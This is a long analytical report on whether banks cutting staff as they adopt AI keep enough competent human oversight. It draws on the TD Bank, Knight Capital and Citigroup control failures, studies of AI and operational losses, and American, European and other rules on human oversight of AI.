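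Hiring thousands of people did not produce careful investigations, so keeping all of them wouldn't guarantee careful work either. But it isn't clear that the AI tools ABN AMRO describes would have helped. GAIVA can summarise what a customer said, and the analysts' mistake was to believe customers without checking. If AI also assembles the rest of the file, people will be left to doubt the explanation and look for evidence, which the bank's staff did badly. The bank could end up with fewer people doing only the hardest part of the work, though they might do it better if the cuts leave them more time for each case.

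The files date from before the cuts, so they can't show whether the cuts did any harm, but they give DNB a baseline. If DNB examined similar files from 2027 and found the same weaknesses or worse ones, that would be some of the best public evidence on whether AI and fewer analysts can do this job.

### TD Bank's "flat cost paradigm"

The TD Bank case involved underinvestment rather than AI. The bank's monitoring software used fixed rules, and the bank would not pay for better rules or enough staff. The case is useful here because it shows what can happen when a bank underfunds this kind of oversight for years, and because investigators documented it in unusual detail.

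In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and to fail to file accurate reports of cash transactions. The plea agreement required it to pay $1.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* puts the total, including other authorities' penalties, at $3.09 billion.

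TD Bank expected that no department's budget would grow from one year to the next, and internally called this the "flat cost paradigm". The bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* that it spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. The two executives in charge of that work praised themselves in their annual self-assessments for keeping to the flat cost paradigm.

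The largest gap was in the software's coverage. From about 2011 it excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions by number, or 74% by value. These unmonitored transactions totalled $18.3 trillion and included both risky and harmless payments. Because they produced no alerts, analysts could not have caught the suspicious ones by reviewing alerts or by sampling closed alerts, as in the worked example.

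Some of TD Bank's existing monitoring could not work. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two monitoring scenarios it had written for larger transfers. These scenarios raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so customers effectively could not trigger these alerts.

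The bank also largely stopped the testing that would have revealed such problems. Banks normally check whether transactions just below a scenario's threshold should have produced an alert, much as investigators might reopen alerts that an AI closed by a narrow margin. From 2018 to 2022 TD did this for only one of its roughly 40 American scenarios. An executive had told an internal committee that the bank tested every scenario this way, and had criticised another bank for stopping.

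Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who sometimes deposited more than a million dollars in cash in a day and gave branch employees over $57,000 in gift cards. Software and staff both flagged his activity. Internal reports in 2020 repeatedly listed companies in his network as extreme outliers, but the executive who received the reports did not read them carefully because she wrongly assumed colleagues also received them. A branch manager wrote that his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions.

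Many of TD's overseers therefore had the skill to see the problem but lacked the authority to fix it. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, employees proposed monitoring electronic transfers, without success. In 2021, a technologist asked a colleague what criminals thought of the bank, and the colleague called it an "easy target".

The bank was short of people as well. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. TD neither admits nor denies the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty plea. When a senior executive raised concerns about resources in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering's response was partly to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". The heads of two important units had no previous experience of the work. Contractors helped reduce the backlog, but employees complained that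 some of the contractors' work was so poor that it created more confusion.

Clearing the old alerts created a second backlog, because analysts found more customers whose accounts the bank ought to close. Closure requests rose by 62.5% in early 2019, and until about that summer only one person on the relevant team reviewed requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, accounts awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. The ABN AMRO customer who made the cash withdrawals benefited from a similar delay on a much smaller scale. A bank that uses AI to find suspicious customers faster will also need enough people to act on the findings.

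A modern system might have helped TD by covering the missing transactions and producing fewer false alerts, and the bank's staff spent years asking for something like it. But executives judged changes to the rules largely by whether they reduced the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them. For transactions involving high-risk countries, they approved only threshold changes that would have no effect or would reduce false alerts. Managers with the same priorities could set an AI system to close more alerts and report the lower volume as an improvement.

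TD Bank was able to rebuild its anti-money-laundering department, but doing so was expensive. According to FinCEN, the bank nearly doubled the department's staff in the six months to May 2024 and agreed to have an independent consultant search its old transactions for suspicious activity it had failed to report. Hiring that many people would be harder if most banks had cut these departments at the same time.

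## Control failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Staff may have only minutes to act when automated trading software goes wrong, whereas TD Bank's staff had years to act on the warning signs they saw. Regulators have documented two such software cases in detail, at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, in 2012 and at Citigroup's London trading business in 2022. Both firms used software that followed fixed rules, not modern AI, and in both cases the trouble began with a human mistake. But their staff, like human-on-the-loop overseers of AI, were meant to step in when the software went wrong.

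### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares traded, and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nobody was using the function.

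In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, where the marker still started Power Peg.

The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market for customers who already had their shares. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

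Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

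The technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to start Power Peg as well.

### Missing procedures and missing knowledge

The SEC blames missing procedures for most of what went wrong at Knight. If the firm had required a second technician to check the installation, that person could have found the missed server. A rule requiring programmers to retest old code after changing it could have exposed the fault in 2005. Knight also gave its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

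Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier, but lost knowledge played a smaller part in the failure than one might expect. The programmers intended to delete the function, so they knew it was still on the servers. They didn't know that it could no longer stop sending orders, because the firm had never discovered this.

Experience is more likely to have mattered in the response to the emails. "Power Peg disabled" might have alarmed someone who remembered what Power Peg did and knew that the new code should have replaced it. After nine years, few of the recipients may have known this, though the SEC did not report who they were or how long they had worked at Knight. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls and procedures, so it had little reason to ask about staff experience, and its findings may understate how much that experience mattered.

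Knight's staff removed the good code because they misunderstood how their own system worked. Better knowledge might have prevented the mistake, but so would a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. A broker can follow such a rule if it accepts losing some business. A bank that stops its payment system harms customers immediately, so its staff need to understand the system well enough to judge whether stopping it is worse than letting it run.

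More reviewers might not have helped. Compliance, business and technology staff had been reviewing Knight's controls since 2011, but they never considered whether SMARS might malfunction. They had to spend much of their time correcting an incomplete list of the firm's controls. In October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

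### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket of shares came to $444 billion.

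The trader checked the value before continuing. The screen normally multiplied the number of units by the latest price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which cancelled an order whatever the trader did. Most were soft blocks, which the trader overrode with a single button. One of the soft warnings should have shown the total value of the basket, but could not because market data was missing. A final box showed that the remaining orders totalled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

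| What happened to the orders | Value | What or who stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled before reaching the trading system | $248 billion | Hard blocks |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion | Software, because of missing data and closed markets |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion | Software |
| Still free to trade after 14 minutes | $24.6 billion | The trader |
| Sold | $1.4 billion | Nobody |

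Software therefore stopped 94% of the basket by value, and the staff who monitored trading stopped none of it. The desk that normally watched such orders was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, it had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. When a European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, the desk answered clients' questions, rang other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. It learned from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order, that Citigroup was the cause.

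Another team monitored trading independently, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader caught the mistake alone. At 09:07 they opened a screen showing the desk's overall risk, expecting a positive position of about $1.075 billion. Instead it showed a negative position of $800 million, concentrated in European shares and growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10.

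Citigroup lost $48 million, and without the trader it would probably have lost much more. Sales had averaged about $100 million a minute. At that pace, the total sold would have more than doubled by the time the monitoring team sent its email, and the software was due to keep trading for the rest of the day.

### Why the trader's last check worked

The trader missed the error on three screens but caught it on a fourth within 15 minutes, so lack of skill explains little. The screens showed different information. Because the price feed was down, the value box showed only the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign. The fourth screen, which showed risk, used data from the trades themselves, and the trader already had a figure in mind to compare it with.

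The same difference matters when people check AI. A loan officer who finds that an AI system's summary of an application supports the system's recommendation has learned little, because the same system produced both. She would learn more by checking the applicant's payslips.

The warnings failed partly because traders were used to them. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk clicked through a similar box, and later said that traders often got it because of problems with market data and price limits. A software change had put the wrong price limits on the orders. The trader had not been told about the change, but noticed that the orders were taking unusually long to complete and asked a colleague. The loss was minor. In both cases the trader ignored the warning and then noticed something odd because they knew what a normal trade looked like.

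A bank that requires a person to approve an AI system's decisions could repeat the mistake with the 711 warnings if that person can accept hundreds of decisions at once with one button. The bank would meet its requirement with practically no check on the decisions.

The covering desk's failure is more relevant to job cuts. Its staff were doing another team's work on top of their own and weren't used to monitoring that kind of order. Cuts could make such temporary cover routine. However, the notices don't show that the regular desk would have caught the error, and Citigroup's monitoring had also failed on ordinary days.

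In May 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it was too large. Citigroup's monitoring desk split the order in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, back to the exchange. The desk didn't know that the trader had also placed a matching sale, which the exchange had rejected too. The trader hadn't told the desk about the sale, and the monitoring software didn't link the two orders or rank alerts by size. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

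In May 2021 an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. Citigroup had sent more than a million by the time its IT staff cancelled them. A software bug had switched off the control against duplicate orders, which also produced the alerts, so the monitoring staff saw nothing wrong. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm fails, and in this case it was the exchange rather than anyone at Citigroup.

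### Weaknesses that Citigroup's overseers had already found

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% and didn't review it again until after the error. It then took four days to restore the old threshold and eleven to add the missing block.

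Some of Citigroup's overseers had warned about its trading controls. In August 2020, 21 months before the error, internal audit reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the order system. It warned that wrong orders might get through and disrupt the market. The audit covered other equity desks, but they used the same system as the trader. Compliance staff reported a similar problem in October. In November an audit of the trader's own business tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, and judged only 61% of the 31 effective.

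The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised the firm's controls in 2019, 2020, 2021 and January 2022. It accepted that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff raised between 2018 and 2022, and the firm intended to fix the rest by the end of 2025. The two British authorities fined it about £62 million in total, after discounts for settling.

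Citigroup's auditors had the skill to find the weakness and warned about it, but the bank did not fix it in time. In terms of the four shortages described at the start, this was a shortage of authority, or at least of urgency.

Both firms' failures support the argument that automatic limits protect a bank better than people watching screens. But people have to choose those limits and keep them up to date, and they need to know the business to do it well. On another Citigroup system, traders changed one limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval the firm required, because they didn't know they needed it. Most of the changes didn't raise the limit, but they show how a limit can drift when nobody oversees it. If a bank adds automatic controls but cuts the staff who maintain them, it may end up with many limits like the 15% threshold.

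### Whether banks with more AI lose more money

Two famous errors are weak evidence of what usually happens when banks automate. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, looked for a pattern across 36 large American banking groups between 2010 and 2018. These groups held about 82% of the American banking industry's assets. Operational losses are those that come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. The study used 259,408 confidential reports of such losses that banks made to the Federal Reserve, far more than public sources contain.

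McLemore and Mihov measured each bank's investment in AI by the share of its American employees with AI skills, according to online CVs and similar records. Their main calculation has the form

losses ÷ assets = *b* × share of AI-skilled staff in the previous year + other factors,

where the other factors include the bank's size, growth, profitability and mix of business, and whatever affected all banks in the same quarter. They found that *b* was positive. A bank with one standard deviation more AI-skilled staff had operational losses about 24% higher. That is $68,416 a quarter for each $1 billion of assets, or $12 million a quarter for the median bank. Such a bank also had 22% to 30% more of the rare, very large losses.

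These amounts are small compared with the ordinary variation in losses, since $68,416 is about a ninth of one standard deviation. Over a year, they total less than 0.03% of assets. AI that reduced bad loans by slightly more than that would offset the extra losses. McLemore and Mihov cite other research suggesting that AI does reduce bad loans, and the ECB's banks reported the same.

The increase came from external fraud, from failures in dealing with clients (including fines and lawsuits) and, less clearly, from system failures. Losses from failed transactions and processes, the category that best fits a typing error like Citigroup's, showed no statistically significant increase. So the study gives little evidence that AI was making that kind of mistake more common.

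AI staffing might not have caused the higher losses. Banks could, for example, have hired AI specialists because they were already losing money to fraud. To address this, McLemore and Mihov looked at where each bank's scientists and engineers had studied. Banks that in 2010 already employed many people from universities strong in AI research could hire AI specialists more easily later. Higher AI staffing that came from these connections also predicted higher losses. The method works only if the connections affected losses only through AI staffing. McLemore and Mihov tested several alternatives, including general computing expertise and regional differences, and the result held. But each bank has only one value for its university connections, so this part of the evidence comes from comparing 36 banks.

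The timing of the losses is more reassuring for banks. Losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff, with no clear sign of an increase after that. McLemore and Mihov think the losses came from early problems, such as connecting AI to old systems and staff learning to work with it. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with their main finding that banks with more AI staff lost more, unless those banks were also still expanding their AI staff fastest.

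Stronger risk management appeared to reduce the extra losses associated with AI. For 17 of the 36 banks, McLemore and Mihov had an index of how strong and independent the risk department was, based on measures such as whether the bank had a designated risk officer and how well information reached senior managers. They calculated that losses were 9% lower than average when both AI staffing and the index were one standard deviation higher. The index stops in 2013, so they assumed each bank's score stayed the same until 2018, though risk departments may have changed in those five years.

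That result supports keeping strong control functions, but it doesn't show how many people they need. The index mostly measures authority and organisation, and a bank could keep its risk officer and reporting lines while cutting half the analysts. The study also provides no direct evidence on job cuts, because it measures AI by the specialists a bank employed rather than by the work AI took over. The study period ends four years before ChatGPT, when bank AI mostly meant systems that made predictions.

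### The "Innovation Tax" paper

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026), a preprint, covers the newer technology but is much weaker evidence. It claims that adopting generative AI reduced American banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, with smaller banks losing 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29. Kikuchi attributes the fall to the cost of computing, specialists and integration, and expects profits to recover.

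The paper counts a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mention any term on a list. The list includes "digital transformation" and "algorithmic trading", which are much older than generative AI, and product names such as "Claude" and "Gemini" that could refer to something else. A bank that mentioned ChatGPT only as a threat would also count.

The paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The abstract describes 809 institutions, but only 126 had complete data, and 41 of those were adopters. The paper reports 24,270 observations of profitability for one of its main calculations, but only 13,777 in its data summary. It attributes the figure of 5.17 points to the smallest quarter of banks in one place and to the smallest three-quarters in another.

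The effect is also suspiciously large. Average return on equity in the data was 10.8%, so adoption would have cut profits by about 40%. By the paper's other measure, return on assets, a typical bank with $5.8 billion of assets would have lost around $27 million a year. That is a lot for a bank to spend on a technology that many had barely begun to use. Kikuchi dates the start of adoption to early 2023, when several American regional banks failed and higher interest rates were hurting others, and those events could easily have affected the two groups of banks differently. When the same paper uses another method, adopters appear slightly more profitable than other banks. Kikuchi's explanation is that better banks adopt AI first, which is possible, but the result needs better data because its sign depends on the method.

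Even a sound version of this study wouldn't show whether oversight had suffered, since a bank's profits can fall because it is spending heavily on good controls. The Federal Reserve's loss reports would be more useful. Researchers could probably also use the CV records that McLemore and Mihov used to count AI specialists to count staff in risk, compliance and operations. They could then compare losses at banks that kept those staff after adopting AI with losses at banks that let them go. They would need several years of data after the cuts to learn much, because there are so few large banks and losses depend so much on rare events.

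## What American and European rules demand of human overseers

Loss data cannot yet show whether banks need the control staff they are cutting, so the number of overseers depends on each bank's judgement and on the rules. American and European rules both call for competent people with the power to act on what they find. Very few of these rules address how many people are needed, and the main American guidance on models leaves out generative AI.

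### Effective challenge in 2011 and in 2026

American banks have worked with the idea of effective challenge since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco passed the guidance on to banks in the western United States in a letter, *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which states that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator needs a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough standing to get the model changed.

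On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. Randall Guynn, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback in the covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the new text, keeps effective challenge almost intact but loosens related provisions.

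| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates a model | Generally staff who neither built nor use it | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| How many people | No number, but banks should allocate resources | No number, but procedures specify the resources |
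| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |

The yearly review was the closest SR 11-7 came to setting a minimum number of staff. Suppose a bank has 900 models, each review takes one person two weeks, and a reviewer works 45 weeks a year. Reviewing every model yearly takes 40 people. If the bank decides that 600 of the models are less important and reviews those every three years, it needs only about 22. It could move the other 18 to its riskiest models, which would fit the purpose of the new guidance, but nothing in SR 26-2 would clearly forbid dismissing them.

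SR 11-7 also called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and where it fails. SR 26-2 is vaguer about documentation, although it mentions that it can help keep operations going. The difference matters most when the person who knew the model has left the bank.

A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will face no supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies had already adopted the same policy for their guidance in general in 2021, so this is less of a retreat than it appears. They can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who thinks a bank has too few validators therefore has to show that the shortage made the bank unsafe or broke a law.

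### The AI that SR 26-2 leaves out

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. SR 26-2 would still cover the credit-scoring model described at the start, because it only makes predictions, but not AI agents like the ones Deutsche Bank uses to investigate suspicious trades.

The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory. That probably excludes much of the software behind the failures at TD Bank, Knight Capital and Citigroup. SR 11-7 defined models slightly more broadly. It included methods based on mathematical theories and did not require them to be complex. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

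There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validators can test a fixed credit model once and expect the results to hold for a while, but a supplier can change the model behind an AI agent at any time, and the agent may give different answers to the same question. Detailed rules written in early 2026 might have become outdated. But Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that the exclusion had left a "live and widening gap between deployment and supervision". It wants banks to name a senior person who is accountable for each high-risk use of AI, even when nobody can explain a particular decision.

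The agencies have since tried to fill the gap mostly by asking questions. In April the OCC (2026) said the three agencies would soon ask for comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. By June examiners were raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October they were asking what limits banks place on agents, whether people still take part in key decisions, and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, mentions no question about how many people a bank has to oversee AI or how it checks their competence.

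The FDIC then invited comments on how it examines banks' computer systems. Among other things, it asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The most detailed American text on the excluded systems is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the agency issued on 4 November to guide its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, following an executive order, and doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people. The OCC (2026) describes sixteen areas that examiners may look at and argues that control should depend on how much damage a system could do. A simple agent that can start payments may need more oversight than a sophisticated one that only drafts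 internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework uses human-in-the-loop in its strict sense, but its definition of human-on-the-loop is more demanding because the person monitoring the AI needs the "authority and practical ability to intervene". An employee who watches forty agents and has time to understand two would not meet that definition, and neither would the Citigroup desk that received 284 alerts in six seconds. The framework also suggests matching human involvement to the volume of work, among other factors. An examiner could use both ideas to question a staff cut, even without a rule about staff numbers.

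Examiners can sort uses of AI into four tiers of risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time lending decisions fall into the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting into the second. The ranking makes sense only if the underwriter does more than accept the AI's suggestion. If a bank gave each underwriter ten times as many files, the AI could end up making the lending decisions even though the software hadn't changed.

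The framework's weakness is that it creates no legal requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, the law firm Steptoe advises banks to check that reviewers can spot an error and step in before it does harm, and warns that appointing a reviewer may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) also notes that state supervisors issued their own AI framework in September.

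The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. This met the OCC's definition of human-in-the-loop oversight, but readers cannot tell how thorough the review was.

### Competence, training and authority in the AI Act

The European Union has gone further and made the competence of overseers a legal requirement. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. It divides them between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it, so a bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

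Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

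A bank could therefore break the law by leaving oversight of its credit model to somebody who doesn't understand lending. It is less clear whether it could do so by having too few competent people. The "support" that Article 26 requires for overseers might include enough colleagues and enough time. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures, so a bank has a good argument for deciding for itself how many overseers it needs.

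The duties apply to fewer banking jobs than one might expect.

| A bank's use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the Act makes an exception |
| Scoring a company that wants a loan | No, the category covers only people |
| Monitoring payments for money laundering | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| Choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss | Yes |

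Many of the jobs that banks plan to cut are in compliance and operations, where most uses of AI are not high-risk. For example, a system that reviewed alerts in place of compliance analysts probably would not be high-risk, although one that helped the bank choose which analysts to dismiss would be.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed those for credit scoring and hiring until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). ABN AMRO had made about 40% of its planned job cuts by March 2026, twenty months before the new date.

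Borrowers get a related right sooner, under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, they can ask for a human to explain and review the decision. The lender therefore needs someone who can work through an application without just repeating the score. But it has to provide a review only when a borrower asks, so a bank where few customers ask might meet its obligations with a very small team.

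### Banking rules that do mention enough staff

The clearest European requirement on staff numbers is in the European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Guidelines on internal governance* (2021). The EBA expects a bank's risk, compliance and audit functions to have "an adequate number of qualified staff". This requirement predates the AI Act and is not about AI. The guidelines do not define "adequate", but they cover the compliance and fraud work that the AI Act mostly leaves out.

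In May 2026 EBA officials applied the same thinking to AI in an interview carried by The Business Times. Ruta Merkeviciute wanted people to check results at many points in a process, and said more complex models need more human control so that a bank can explain the outcome to its supervisor. She said the EBA had been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers were overseeing AI properly, including in repetitive middle- and back-office work.

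Banks' savings estimates may leave out the cost of those checks along the way. Bank executives told the EBA that they needed new talent to use AI tools, which is a different need from having people to carry out the checks. But Merkeviciute's comments in an interview have no legal force, and they included no minimum number of checks.

Britain relies on holding individuals responsible. Since 2016 each senior manager at a bank has had a written list of responsibilities, and the authorities can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration. An executive who removes half of a monitoring team might worry about a similar fine. The threat of a fine is probably weaker when damage appears slowly, because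 by then the executive may have left and several others will have shared the decision.

Singapore has addressed staffing for AI more directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They cover the "capabilities and capacity" a firm needs for the AI it uses, while most other texts leave out capacity. Because these would be guidelines, a firm that fell short of them would not automatically be breaking the law.

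### Whether required oversight works

All these rules assume that competent people with authority will correct a bad AI system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption for one kind of fault, discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated.

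Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

These people had relevant jobs, so the result is more worrying than a similar one from students. But discrimination is especially hard to see one case at a time. Suppose an AI system recommends loans for 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A loan officer who sees 20 of each would see, on average, 12 men and 10 women recommended. About three times in ten, she would see at least as many women recommended as men. By the usual statistical standards, she would need to see nearly 400 of each to detect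 the difference reliably.

Even a well-trained loan officer couldn't detect bias from a single file, though an analyst with the whole bank's records could find it in an afternoon. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on loan officers to catch bias, but weaker evidence about the risk and compliance staff who look at results in bulk. It also doesn't show whether loan officers miss errors visible in a single application, such as an income that doesn't match the payslips.

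Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), thinks such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies, most of which rely on people to check an algorithm's recommendations, and argued that the evidence shows people generally can't do this. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and lets the agency and the supplier blame the person checking it when something goes wrong.

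Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. For a bank, the equivalent might be a test with planted errors before the AI goes live. None of the rules described above clearly requires such a test, though the OCC's framework includes testing as one of its sixteen areas.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share many of Green's doubts but note that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. They can keep a service running in an emergency, take responsibility, or treat an applicant with dignity. On this view, a rule fails when its drafters don't decide which of these jobs they want done. A bank employee who explains refusals to customers may do so well but catch no errors, as at some of the banks the ECB visited.

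Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the right information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act deals fairly well with power and information. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that intentions were part of the problem, because participants thought their job was to serve the company. More training would not change that, but changes to pay and reporting lines might. SR 11-7 covered this in its list under "incentives". SR 26-2 replaced that with independence, which leaves a validator free to object to a model but doesn't necessarily give them a reason to.

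Green's criticism is also less damaging where oversight is only one of several protections. The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data and risk management, so a bank can't lawfully make up for a bad credit model by assigning a person to oversee it. The criticism applies more strongly to AI that no such standards cover, including most AI agents in banking.

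### Whether an authority can object to a staff cut

None of these rules gives a bank supervisor a general right to approve job cuts in advance. The closest provision in European banking law requires a bank to get approval from the board members who oversee its executives before it removes its head of risk management. That decision stays inside the bank, and the rule doesn't require approval for cuts to the rest of the risk department.

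Supervisors have stronger powers once they find a problem. The ECB can order a bank to strengthen its governance and controls, and can restrict its business. In the United States, an agency that finds an unsafe practice or a violation can order a bank to hire qualified employees, and can require that the agency approve them. An authority could therefore in effect reverse a staff cut, but only after it had evidence of harm or serious risk. By then many of the staff would have left, and rebuilding can be expensive, as TD Bank found.

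American examiners may also find it harder than before to act early. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to drop recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she warned the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI.

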